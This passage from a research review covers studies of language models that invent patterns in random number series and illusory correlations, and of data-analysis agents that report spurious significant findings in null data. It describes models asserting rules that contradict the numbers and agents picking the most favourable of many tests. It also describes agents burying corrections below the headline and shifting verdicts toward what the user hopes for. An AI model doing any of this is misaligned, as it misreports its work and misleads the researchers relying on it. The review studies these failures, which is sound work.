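term = 2 + 31k − 55·k(k − 1)/2 + 95·k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 − 125·k(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)/24

gives all five numbers exactly, and −68 for the sixth. This is a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable coefficients and can therefore fit any five numbers whatsoever. Its success was certain before anyone saw the series, so the fit is no evidence that the rule produced it. The formula saves no space either, because its coefficients (2, 31, −55, 95 and −125) take at least as long to write down as the original numbers.

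Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a different rule, in which the series starts with 2 and 33 and every later term is the square of 2n − 3, plus two if n is odd and at least five. This also fits, but it predicts 81 for the sixth number. The rule copies the first two numbers, so it explains only 9, 25 and 51. Chance produces any particular three numbers about once in 970,000 tries. The rule is therefore a better explanation than chance only if an observer would have given it a probability above one in 970,000 before seeing the series. That is hard to argue for a list of odd squares with a correction to the last one, because many other powers, starting points and corrections would have been just as plausible.

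### What five models said about 724 series

Ishikawa and colleagues took their title from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that the human mind supposes "more order and regularity in the world than it finds". They prepared 724 series of five whole numbers. Some followed a simple rule: arithmetic series, geometric series, and "difference" series, in which the gaps between numbers grow by a fixed amount. Others were near-regular series, made by changing one number in a regular series by 1. The rest were 100 random series and 100 series that rose by random steps.

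GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each received every series. The plain prompt was to explain "the regularity" in one sentence, which presupposes that there is one. A permissive prompt also allowed the model to call the series random if it found no significant regularity. o3 judged every answer. A pattern passed if it was consistent with the five numbers, even if it was not the rule that produced them. For random and near-regular series, the answer "random" also passed.

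On the 100 random series, the average pass rate rose from 26.8% with the plain prompt to 78.0% with the permissive one. The table shows how often each model called a random series random, and how often it gave a pattern that the judge rejected. In the remaining cases the judge accepted the pattern.

| Model | "Random", plain prompt | Rejected pattern, plain prompt | "Random", permissive prompt | Rejected pattern, permissive prompt |
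|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 92% | 83% | 17% |
| o3 | 28% | 48% | 87% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 57% | 93% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 69% | 30% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 100% | 86% | 14% |

With the plain prompt, the three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini) all did better than GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which answer directly. Allowing the models to say "random" made a bigger difference than reasoning. With that permission, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 passed far more often than Gemini, whose pass rate went from 31% to 30%. The study does not explain why only Gemini did not improve.

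The permissive prompt did not make models worse at finding clear rules. The average pass rate stayed at 100% on arithmetic series and rose slightly on the geometric and difference series. Four of the five models could therefore separate clear rules from noise quite well once the prompt mentioned both possibilities. GPT-3.5 likewise called short coin sequences random when Bigelow and colleagues offered it that choice.

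Most of the rules the models invented contradicted the numbers, and the wording of the plain prompt cannot excuse that. Someone who asks for "the regularity" usually has one in mind, so a sensible reader should consider a rule more likely, but a model could always have offered a polynomial that fits the numbers. GPT-4.1 instead explained 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24, which is right for the first two steps and wrong for the third. Other answers from o3 and o4-mini appealed to atomic numbers, tarot, football players and telephone country codes.

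Accepted patterns could also be accidents. o3's answer for 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 was that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. This is true, but only two numbers are in even positions, so they have only one difference. The only coincidence is that 86, 59 and 32 are evenly spaced, which happens in about one random series in 200. Among 100 random series, there is a 40% chance of finding at least one such case, and o3 could have used many other kinds of coincidence too.

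### Almost a pattern

The near-regular series remained difficult even with the permissive prompt. Average pass rates were 54% for near-arithmetic series, 45% for near-geometric ones and 52% for near-difference ones, all well below the 78% for random series.

In the series 6, 14, 23, 30, 38, each number is 8 more than the last, except that the third is one too high. There are 81 arithmetic series, and each has five numbers that can be moved up or down by one, so at most 810 series of this kind exist. A process that picks one of them is about 12 million times as likely to produce this series as chance is. The right answer is therefore "add 8, with one number off by one". Models often gave the rule and ignored the exception, as o3 did when it called 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 "simply an arithmetic progression".

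Ishikawa and colleagues see this as further support for Bacon, since the models again reported more order than the data contained. But ignoring a small exception to a real rule is a much less serious mistake than inventing a rule for noise. The scoring sometimes favoured worse explanations. For the series 6, 14, 23, 30, 38, o4-mini received a pass for saying that it adds 8, then 9, then 7, and repeats. This rule fits every number but predicts 47 next, whereas the underlying series continues with 46. A model that answered "add 8" would have failed, despite predicting the next number correctly.

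The scoring also obscured a drawback of the permissive prompt, because it counted calling a near-regular series random as a pass, even though the evidence for a rule is overwhelming. With this prompt, the share of answers that gave an acceptable rule for near-difference series fell from 42% to 32% on average. For o4-mini, which called 59% of these series random, it fell from 64% to 27%. Allowing models to answer "random" therefore greatly reduced false patterns, but it also made some models miss real patterns that contained a single error.

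### Did o3 know that its rules were wrong?

o3 gave 100 answers about random series under the plain prompt, but accepted only 52 of them when it acted as the judge. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 asserted patterns it recognised as incorrect.

The experiment does not show what o3 had worked out when it wrote the answer, because the judging prompt explained how each series was made, so o3 did not have to recognise that this one was random. The prompt also gave o3 a specific rule to check, and checking a rule against five numbers is easier than finding one. The result shows only that o3 could spot the error later, in a separate conversation and with more information.

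The effect of the permissive prompt is better evidence. o3 answered "random" for 87 random series with that prompt and 28 with the plain one, so for at least 59 series it gave a pattern with the plain prompt but said "random" with the permissive one. It could evidently have given the better answer for many of these with the plain prompt too. But this doesn't show that o3 knew its rules were false, because the permissive prompt also suggested "random" as an answer. Researchers could test this directly by showing o3 its own rule, without revealing the source of the series, and asking whether the rule gives each number. They could also check whether o3 had already rejected the rule in its reasoning before it answered.

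The judge, o3, seems fairly reliable, though the check was small. It disagreed with the researchers about whether an answer was acceptable in only one of 21 trials. In that case, the series was 85, 1, 3, 34, 1, and Gemini had explained everything after the 85 as a cycle through the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers. o3 rejected this explanation, although it fits the series.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2026. The test would cost little to rerun, and asking each model to predict a sixth number would show whether its rule can predict a new number or only fits the first five.

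### More evidence or better evidence?

An invented pattern can also be a connection between two things. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted three psychology experiments and gave them to nine models and about 100 people per task. Each model answered each task 100 times.

In the community task, the subject reads 39 statements about good and bad acts by two groups of animals. In one, a squirrel shares its winter nuts with an elderly turtle. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of the acts are good in both. The subject then chooses which group to pick a teammate from. The investment task has the same form, with 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company and 8 good and 4 bad reports about another.

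The third task has two stories about events that may or may not be connected. In one, a manager sees a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker the day before the manager is refused a promotion. In the other, the families of the owners of three rival construction companies stay at the same guesthouse, and later all three companies raise their prices. The subject rates how connected the events are from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning "uncertain".

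| Subject | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled version) | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
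| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result for the two choices, because the proportion of good to bad statements is the same in both groups. By this measure, most of the models falsely associated the larger group with being good, and did so more strongly than people did.

However, the larger group can be the better choice even when both samples have the same proportion of good behaviour. Suppose the subject initially considers every rate of good behaviour equally likely. The estimate for a group with h good acts out of n is then (h + 1)/(n + 2), the formula for a coin of unknown bias. This gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but a subject who wants the better teammate should still pick the larger group every time, so choosing the smaller group 0% of the time could be rational.

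Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, make this argument about the 1976 experiment that the community task is based on, which used the same numbers. They also show that the argument does not fully justify the participants' answers, which implied rates of 66% and 56% for good behaviour, a far wider gap than the formula gives. The models only chose between the two groups, so their answers cannot show whether they exaggerated the gap.

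The comparison with people has a similar problem. Each person chose once, but each row of the table contains 100 answers from one model. A person with a slight preference for the larger group would also choose it every time if asked 100 times. The community prompt even told subjects that there was no right or wrong answer.

Mai and colleagues have a good reply in one of their control experiments, on four of the models. They made the larger group slightly worse, with 16 good acts out of 24 (66.7%) against 9 out of 13 (69.2%) for the smaller group. The formula then gives 66.7% for the smaller group and 65.4% for the larger. All four models still chose the larger group between 65% and 78% of the time. On the matching investment task, three of the four chose the larger company more often.

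A more cautious starting belief could justify these choices too. If the subject starts as though it had already seen five good and five bad acts from each group, the estimates are 61.8% for the larger group and 60.9% for the smaller. But another control makes this explanation unlikely. When both groups had 13 statements, with 9 good acts in one and 7 in the other, the same starting belief gives 60.9% and 52.2%. That advantage is nearly ten times as large, so a model following such a belief should have chosen the better group much more consistently. Here is what the models did:

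| Model | Chose the larger, slightly worse group | Chose the better of two equal-sized groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% | 61% |

The models seem to have favoured the option with more favourable evidence, beyond what that evidence implied about quality. GPT-4o's figures are harder to interpret. It chose one of the two groups 63% of the time even when they had equal numbers and equal rates, perhaps because of the particular acts described. A preference for the better-known option could also explain part of the effect.

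Psychologists call a connection inferred from totals alone a pseudocontingency. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) gives the example of someone who usually takes the train, is usually late, and concludes that the train causes the lateness. The totals don't support this, because the person may be late just as often by bike. In the community task, most statements are about the larger group and most describe good acts, which can lead to the same mistake. Bott reports that people sometimes make it even when the real connection is the opposite, as it was for the slightly worse group.

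### Connecting the dots in a story

The average model rated the connections in the stories at 5.37, about 24% higher than people did. But 4 may not be the correct rating, because many readers would reasonably suspect an agreement when three competitors meet and then all raise their prices. The people in the study also averaged more than 4.

The controls again give better evidence than the baseline. Mai and colleagues wrote one version of each story with evidence against a connection, such as a promotion decision made before the emails began, and another with direct proof of one. Four models rated the first kind at about 2.6 and the second at 6.6 to 7.0, so their ratings did depend on the evidence. But GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories 6.24, close to its 6.98 for direct proof, which makes little allowance for coincidence. The result held in eight more stories about scholarships, insurance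 claims and similar topics. Across all ten stories, the four models' average ratings ranged from 4.5 to 6.2.

Asking models to think step by step made their answers more like people's, but differences remained. The models chose the smaller group 20 percentage points less often than people did, compared with 31 points less often without step-by-step thinking, and their ratings of the stories were 11% higher than people's.

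### Steering models away from false connections

Mai and colleagues then examined the internal workings of three of the open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the distilled DeepSeek-R1. They first wrote reminders to reduce the models' errors. For the group and company tasks, they told the model to label each statement good or bad, work out the proportions and ignore the totals. For the stories, they asked it to give alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty. With the reminder, the distilled DeepSeek chose the smaller group 50% of the time, up from 28%, but Llama's rate rose only from 17% to 25%. Ratings of the stories fell by between 17% and 26%.

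They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to see what the reminders changed. Human experts, using suggestions from GPT-4o, sorted the features into categories such as "negative behaviours". In the community task, the reminder increased the activity of negative-behaviour features by 9% to 17%. In the stories, features linked to analysis became more active and those linked to plot details became less active.

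Mai and colleagues infer that the false connections may come from too much attention to frequent good acts and vivid details. A simpler possibility is that the features changed because the reminders themselves contain words such as "harmful", "alternative explanations" and "uncertainty". Features for these ideas should become active when the model reads those words, whatever causes the original errors. A control reminder of similar length produced smaller or less consistent changes, but it did not mention those ideas.

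The researchers used steering to test the cause more directly. They selected the ten features that the reminder had changed most, then added a small amount of the same changes to the model's activations as it wrote its answer without seeing the reminder.

| Model | Chose the smaller group, before and after | Rating of the stories, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% → 35% | 5.94 → 4.48 |
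| DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled version) | 28% → 57% | 4.14 → 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% → 32% | 5.12 → 4.04 |

The effect is large, but a control on Llama shows that much of it does not depend on choosing those ten features. When the researchers picked ten features at random and applied the reminder's changes to them, the model chose the smaller group 29% of the time. With about 100 answers in each condition, that is not reliably different from the 35% for the chosen features. On the stories, the random features lowered the rating only to 5.31, so the chosen features clearly did more there. Steering in a completely random direction had almost no effect.

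Steering can also make answers worse. At the chosen strength, quality scores changed by around 5%, and a few of Llama's 100 answers in each task were unusable. At five times that strength, about a third were unusable. The reported tests also steer models only on the ambiguous stories, where a method that made the model doubt every connection would do well. To rule that out, we would need to know how a steered model rates the connection when the story contains direct proof.

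### The gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is a false pattern too, since it assumes that a coin corrects its own imbalances.

People also tend to judge sequences that alternate more often than chance as more random. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* (Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that a sequence looks most random when 60% to 70% of the flips differ from the one before, although a fair coin averages 50%. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) reports the same preference for alternation, so long as it is not perfectly regular. This preference can be reasonable. If rules tend to produce long runs more often than alternations, a sequence with few long runs is better evidence for chance. It becomes a fallacy when someone uses it to predict the next flip. A person who gives tails a 60% chance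 after every head loses only about 0.03 bits per flip in forecasting a fair coin, but could lose money by betting on that forecast.

Capable models have mostly answered direct questions about the fallacy correctly for some time. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era ten questions about beliefs, including one on the chance of tails after a run of heads. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. However, these are classic psychology questions, so a model could have learned the answers from a textbook.

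Their forecasting test is harder to memorise. A model saw 40 values of a series in which each value depends partly on the last:

next value = constant + ρ × last value + random noise

If ρ is 0, the last value does not help predict the next one, and if ρ is close to 1, high values tend to stay high. Bini and colleagues calculated the ρ implied by each model's forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the values were more persistent than they were, as people do. The larger models came close to the true ρ. Telling a model to act as a rational investor helped a little.

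A model can know the textbook answer and still fail to act on it. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models on a slot machine whose results were independent of one another. After a series of losses, some models described the machine as hot or cold, and some concluded from a few spins that small bets worked better. The frequency of such language varied considerably between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's random draws and Gemma 3 12B's coin forecasts also showed traces of the fallacy.

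Warning a model about biases may not help either. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompts meant to correct errors of judgement lowered accuracy by 4.4% on average across GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their questions covered errors such as anchoring on an irrelevant number and clinging to sunk costs, but not coin flips, so the study did not test whether a warning would reduce the gambler's fallacy in current models.

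## What data-analysis agents report when there is no effect

A chatbot that explains a number series gives a single rule, which a reader can check. A data-analysis agent can run hundreds of statistical tests on a dataset and choose which result to report. Even if the agent runs every test correctly, the finding it reports can be false, because it chose that finding after seeing the results.

### How a correct test gives a false finding

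When a treatment does nothing, the p-value from a test of its effect is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less, so 5% of studies of such a treatment will produce a false positive. This rate holds only if the researcher chooses the test without looking at the results.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give the example of an agent that studies whether a higher minimum wage affects employment, and can look at either teenagers or adults. Suppose the wage affects neither group, the two p-values are independent, and the agent reports the group with the lower one. If the teenagers' p-value is p, the adults' is higher with probability 1 − p, so the agent is most likely to report teenagers when they look affected by chance. Among the datasets where it reports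 them,

probability that the teenagers' p-value is u or less = 2u − u²

For u = 0.05 this is 9.75%, almost twice the intended rate, although nothing is wrong with the test. It is also the probability that at least one of two independent tests is significant, 1 − 0.95². For k independent tests the probability is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
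| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 18 | 60% |
| 36 | 84% |
| 76 | 98% |

An agent can raise its false-positive rate without running many tests. If it plots 18 outcomes, notices a large difference in one and tests only that one, it can truthfully report a single test, but its false-positive rate will be close to the rate for testing all 18.

### A job programme that did nothing

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites. They randomly assigned half the participants at each site to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months. The programme did not appear in the equations that generated the outcomes, so its true effect on every outcome was zero.

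The researchers told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent could explore the data freely, comparing outcomes, dates and groups of participants. The researchers specified the statistical method and asked the agent to discuss the exploratory nature of its finding and the alternatives it had considered. They did not offer "no finding" as an answer, though an agent could still lead with a result that was not significant.

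GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result in 97 of 99 usable reports (98%), GPT-6.1 Sol in 88 of 100, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 52 of 97 (54%).

Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 main comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets. They are correlated, since people with jobs tend to have higher earnings and less debt, and for tests of this kind correlation can only lower the figure. Luna reached 98%, so it must have run tests beyond these 18. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. Subgroups add tests quickly, since testing every outcome at both dates separately for each of the four sites makes 72.

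When Opus led with a significant result, it counted a median of 378 tests, compared with 90 for Luna, so Opus's lower rate does not mean that it searched less. If Opus searched as widely on the other datasets, it almost certainly had significant results there too but led with something else.

Each agent also saved a program that repeated only its chosen analysis. Luna wrote the programs tested here for a version of the trial in which employment changed, but with the same prompt and method. On fresh datasets with no effect, they gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a valid 5% test should. The analyses were therefore sound, and the false findings came from choosing among them.

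An experiment on real data supports this. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants before and after a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage, and asked it to lead with the most statistically compelling result. They repeated this on about 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. Two stronger models reviewed the analyses and judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound. But Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a particular measure of employment when that measure gave the lowest p-value.

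Simulated data might also encourage unusual behaviour, so the researchers built null data from three published studies: a workplace wellness programme, a financial information video for mothers, and a survey of consumers. For the first two, they shuffled the records of who had received the treatment. For the survey, they invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna presented a significant result as its main finding on 99 of 102 such datasets (97%). The researchers had disguised the studies, and a search of the agents' logs found no mention of the studies' authors or titles.

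Luna's reports of significant results barely help a reader tell whether the programme had an effect. Gunsilius and colleagues ran another 100 simulated trials in which the programme raised employment at 12 months by 6.2 percentage points. Luna led with a significant result in all 99 usable reports, compared with 98% when there was no effect. By Bayes' rule, such a report multiplies the odds of a real effect by only about 1.02. A test of employment chosen in advance was significant in 79% of these trials, compared with 5% when there was no effect, so a significant result on that test multiplies the odds by about 16.

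Luna's choice of outcome was more informative than its p-value. The programme had really changed four of the 18 outcomes, and Luna picked one of those four in 87 of the 99 reports.

### Corrections that seldom reach the headline

A researcher can correct for running many tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction does the same to the lowest p-value but is slightly less strict with the others. The agents often applied such corrections without being asked. The table covers only the reports that led with a significant result, and "opening" means the first 800 characters.

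| Agent | Tests counted (median) | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Said in the opening that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 54% |

No agent submitted a corrected p-value as its result. However, the Claude models often warned early in the report that the finding did not survive correction or could be due to chance. If we leave out reports with such a warning in the opening, the false-positive rates are about 97% for Luna, 72% for Sol, 26% for Sonnet and 25% for Opus. Someone using the Claude models would therefore be much less likely to be misled if they read the reports than if they only collected the p-values.

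The corrections also have a statistical weakness, because the agents counted the tests they happened to run. Bonferroni's guarantee holds only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes any test the agent would have reported if the data had looked different. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it repeated the task on random subsets of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

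Inconsistent correction can also hide real effects. Sol reported the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets with a real effect on employment. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these runs and made no correction in the other nine, so two runs with nearly the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions. Of the 49 effects, 30 remained significant. A correction based on how Sol's choice of this analysis depends on the data would have kept 39 significant. Gunsilius and colleagues propose estimating that dependence in practice by rerunning the agent on subsets of the data.

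Agents can also refuse to pick the most favourable result. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of runs, and its choice of analysis did not measurably depend on the p-value. It sometimes recognised the study, but it declined just as often after the researchers disguised the data. Yet it led with a significant result for 74% of the job programmes that had no effect. Perhaps the problem was more obvious in the restaurant task, which explicitly asked for the most significant result, than in the job-programme task, which asked for a compelling and defensible one.

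### When "no" is an allowed answer

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents a task in which they could report finding nothing. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. It had to look for a model that forecast returns better than the historical mean, which is the average of all returns so far.

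The agent finished with one of three verdicts: its model would beat the historical mean, its model would not, or it had found no predictability and was stopping. It could make up to 40 calls to run code and evaluate models. The instructions did not specify how strong the evidence for a positive verdict had to be.

Liu generated the returns from the equation

next return = constant + β × predictor + random noise

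In the 110 null samples, β was 0. In the other samples, one of the eight series was a real predictor that explained 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the variance in returns. Even the strongest of these is hard to find, because its correlation with returns is 0.1 and accidental correlations over 700 months are typically about 0.04.

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on each of the eight series and on the average return over the past year, with Holm's correction for nine tests. The first two columns of results below show how often each agent and the test gave a positive verdict.

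| Agent | No predictor | Predictor explaining 1% | Detection compared with an equally permissive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | −10 or +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 or −1 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | −3 or +11 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | −42 or −26 points |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | |

By chance, somewhat more of the null samples than expected contained a spurious result. At least one of the eight series passed an uncorrected 5% test in 51% of the 80 ordinary samples, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation. But the conventional test gave a false positive in only 8% of all 110 samples. On the 80 ordinary samples, the false-positive rates for Opus, Terra and Qwen were 36%, 42% and 40%. These are closer to the rate for an analyst who believes any uncorrected significant result than to the rate for one who corrects for multiple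 tests.

Opus and Terra detected more real predictors than the test, but they also claimed success more often when no real predictor existed. For a fair comparison, Liu relaxed the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. The last column of the table gives two estimates of the remaining difference in detection, one from 8,000 fresh null samples and one from the samples the agents had analysed. For the three commercial agents, every estimate's uncertainty range includes zero, so the experiment shows no clear advantage for either the agents or the test. The task favoured the test, which directly examined the only kind of predictor that could exist.

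Qwen was clearly worse than the test. It gave a positive verdict on 40% of the ordinary null samples and 44% of those with the strongest predictor, so its verdicts carried almost no information about the data. When Liu ran it three times on each of 20 samples with that predictor, all three verdicts agreed for only 15% of the samples, less than the 25% expected from three flips of a fair coin. The commercial agents' verdicts agreed for between 70% and 85% of the samples.

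One defence of these agents is that Liu did not ask for a 5% test. In the runs without a stated threshold, the commercial agents gave a positive verdict exactly when they put the probability of beating the historical mean at 50% or more. Their verdict was therefore closer to a bet at even odds, which can be reasonable on weaker evidence than a 5% test requires.

The verdicts did badly even as bets on how the submitted models would perform on unseen data. Liu tested the models on a further 360 months. After a positive verdict, Opus's models beat the historical mean 41% of the time, against an average stated probability of 59%. The figures were 48% against 69% for Sol, 35% against 66% for Terra and 8% against 54% for Qwen. Some of these losses were bad luck, since a model with a real but weak predictor can lose over 360 months, but a calibrated forecaster would have allowed for that.

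A forecaster could use a commercial agent's model when the agent gave a positive verdict and the historical mean otherwise. Where the strongest predictor was present, this rule would have produced slightly better forecasts than always using the mean, though the improvement was smaller than with the conventional test. On the ordinary null samples, following any of the four agents gave worse forecasts than using the mean.

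### What a 5% rule gains and loses

Liu then added a one-sentence rule to the instructions that the agent should give a positive verdict only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". The rule did not specify a test or correction. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the rule, in case their developer had updated the models.

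| Agent | False positives, without and with the rule | Detection of a 1% predictor, without and with the rule | Detection by a comparably strict conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% | 25% |

Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on null samples changed from positive to negative and none changed the other way. The results are consistent with a false-positive rate of 5% or less, but the uncertainty range for Opus extends to 8%.

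A stricter standard was bound to reduce detection somewhat. Opus's detection rate fell about as much as a good test's would, and it still detected 45% of the predictors. The rates for Sol and Terra fell far more than their low false-positive rates required. Liu does not establish why. Sol and Terra may have counted every model they had tried as a separate test, even when several were nearly identical. With 40 tests, Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold for a single p-value from 0.05 to 0.00125, which a weak predictor will rarely reach.

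Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how common real predictors are. Suppose one dataset in ten contains a predictor that explains 1% of the variance and the rest contain none. The rule would raise the share of Opus's positive verdicts that are right from about a fifth to more than 60%, but it would lower the share of real predictors that Opus finds from 74% to 45%. An analyst who can easily check each candidate on new data might prefer to work without the rule, while one who will publish or invest based on the verdict should prefer to use it.

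### A sentence about earlier research

Information about earlier research also changed the verdicts. In a separate experiment, Liu gave the three commercial agents the same 160 samples with different additions to the instructions. In one version, Liu told the agents that earlier research indicated a real signal. In another, Liu told them that forecasting was very unlikely to work. A neutral version included neither claim.

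| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The percentages are the share of positive verdicts across a mix of null samples and samples with a real predictor. The optimistic sentence also increased positive verdicts on the null samples alone.

These simulated returns were flawed because Liu had built them by reusing a limited set of past shocks. Some sequences repeated, and some of Terra's models exploited the repeats. When Liu counted all such runs in the way least favourable to the result, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical versions was still 42 percentage points, down from 53.

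An agent can be right to take earlier research into account, since that research can change the prior odds. But its verdict then combines the data with what the user told it, so a user who treats the verdict as independent support for the earlier research counts the same evidence twice.

### Why the rates differ so much

Two models took part in both studies. Sol's false-positive rate was 88% on the job programme and 16% on the returns, while Opus's was 54% and 34%. The model with the higher rate differed between the studies, and neither model has a single false-positive rate that applies to every analysis. The studies differed in several ways, and neither varied these separately, so we can't tell from them how much each difference mattered.

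The instructions are one likely cause. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding, while Liu let the agent conclude that there was none. Allowing models to answer "random" had a large effect on most of those that explained number series, and it may matter here too.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether an instructor's beauty affects student ratings. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and was told to answer no if evidence for a relationship was lacking. When the researchers shuffled every column to destroy all relationships, the average answers ranged from 7 to 32.

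In a few of these runs, the agent still answered with a strong yes. Sometimes it misunderstood statistical significance. Other times it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value, so fixing the question reduced selection but did not eliminate it. Having another copy of the agent review each analysis did not reliably identify the bad runs. The reviewer estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer, and its estimates correlated only weakly (0.18) with what happened on the shuffled data.

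The breadth of the search also matters. An agent on the job programme could change the outcome, the date and the group of participants, and these choices can give very different p-values. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a much narrower search in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*. They randomly assigned an imaginary treatment to real records, such as product reviews and racing results. The outcome was fixed, and the agent could change only which facts from before the treatment it used to make the comparison more precise. It had ten rounds and saw the estimated effect and p-value after each.

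Each of eleven models analysed 240 of these null experiments. Their false-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% and averaged 11.1%, compared with 7.5% for the analysis they had chosen before seeing any results. Ten independent tests would have given a rate of 40%. The increase was much smaller because all the analyses compared the same outcome in the same people, so their p-values tended to rise and fall together.

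The studies also counted different things as findings. Gunsilius and colleagues counted any leading result with a p-value of 0.05 or less, even if the agent then said it could be chance. Liu counted only the agent's final verdict. Without the job-programme reports that opened with such a warning, Opus's rate falls to about 25%, below its 34% on the returns. Sol's rate is still about 72%, so the counting method explains little of the difference for Sol.

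An agent's conclusion can also change when its estimates barely change. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to choose the result closest to the user's hypothesis had little effect on the estimates of two agents, but reversed the conclusion of one of them.

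## When the user wants a finding

An agent that reports an effect in null data may have mistaken noise for a signal, or it may have read the data correctly and still given the user the finding they wanted. The two reports can look identical, but the failures need different remedies, since better statistics would help only with the first.

Researchers can separate errors caused by noise from errors caused by the user's wishes if they give an agent the same data with different requests. Suppose the agent reports a finding in 20% of null datasets after a neutral question, and in 50% after the user says they hope for one. Noise alone accounts for the 20%, and the change in the request accounts for the other 30 percentage points. A complete test would also measure how often the agent detects real effects.

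Going along with the user is a form of sycophancy, which training on human preferences may encourage. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term has no consistent definition. It also covers excessive praise and withheld criticism, but here it means changing a conclusion because of what the user wants, when the evidence hasn't changed. A user's hope is very weak evidence, if it is evidence at all, unlike the earlier research mentioned in Liu's prompts.

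### Refusing a request is not recognising noise

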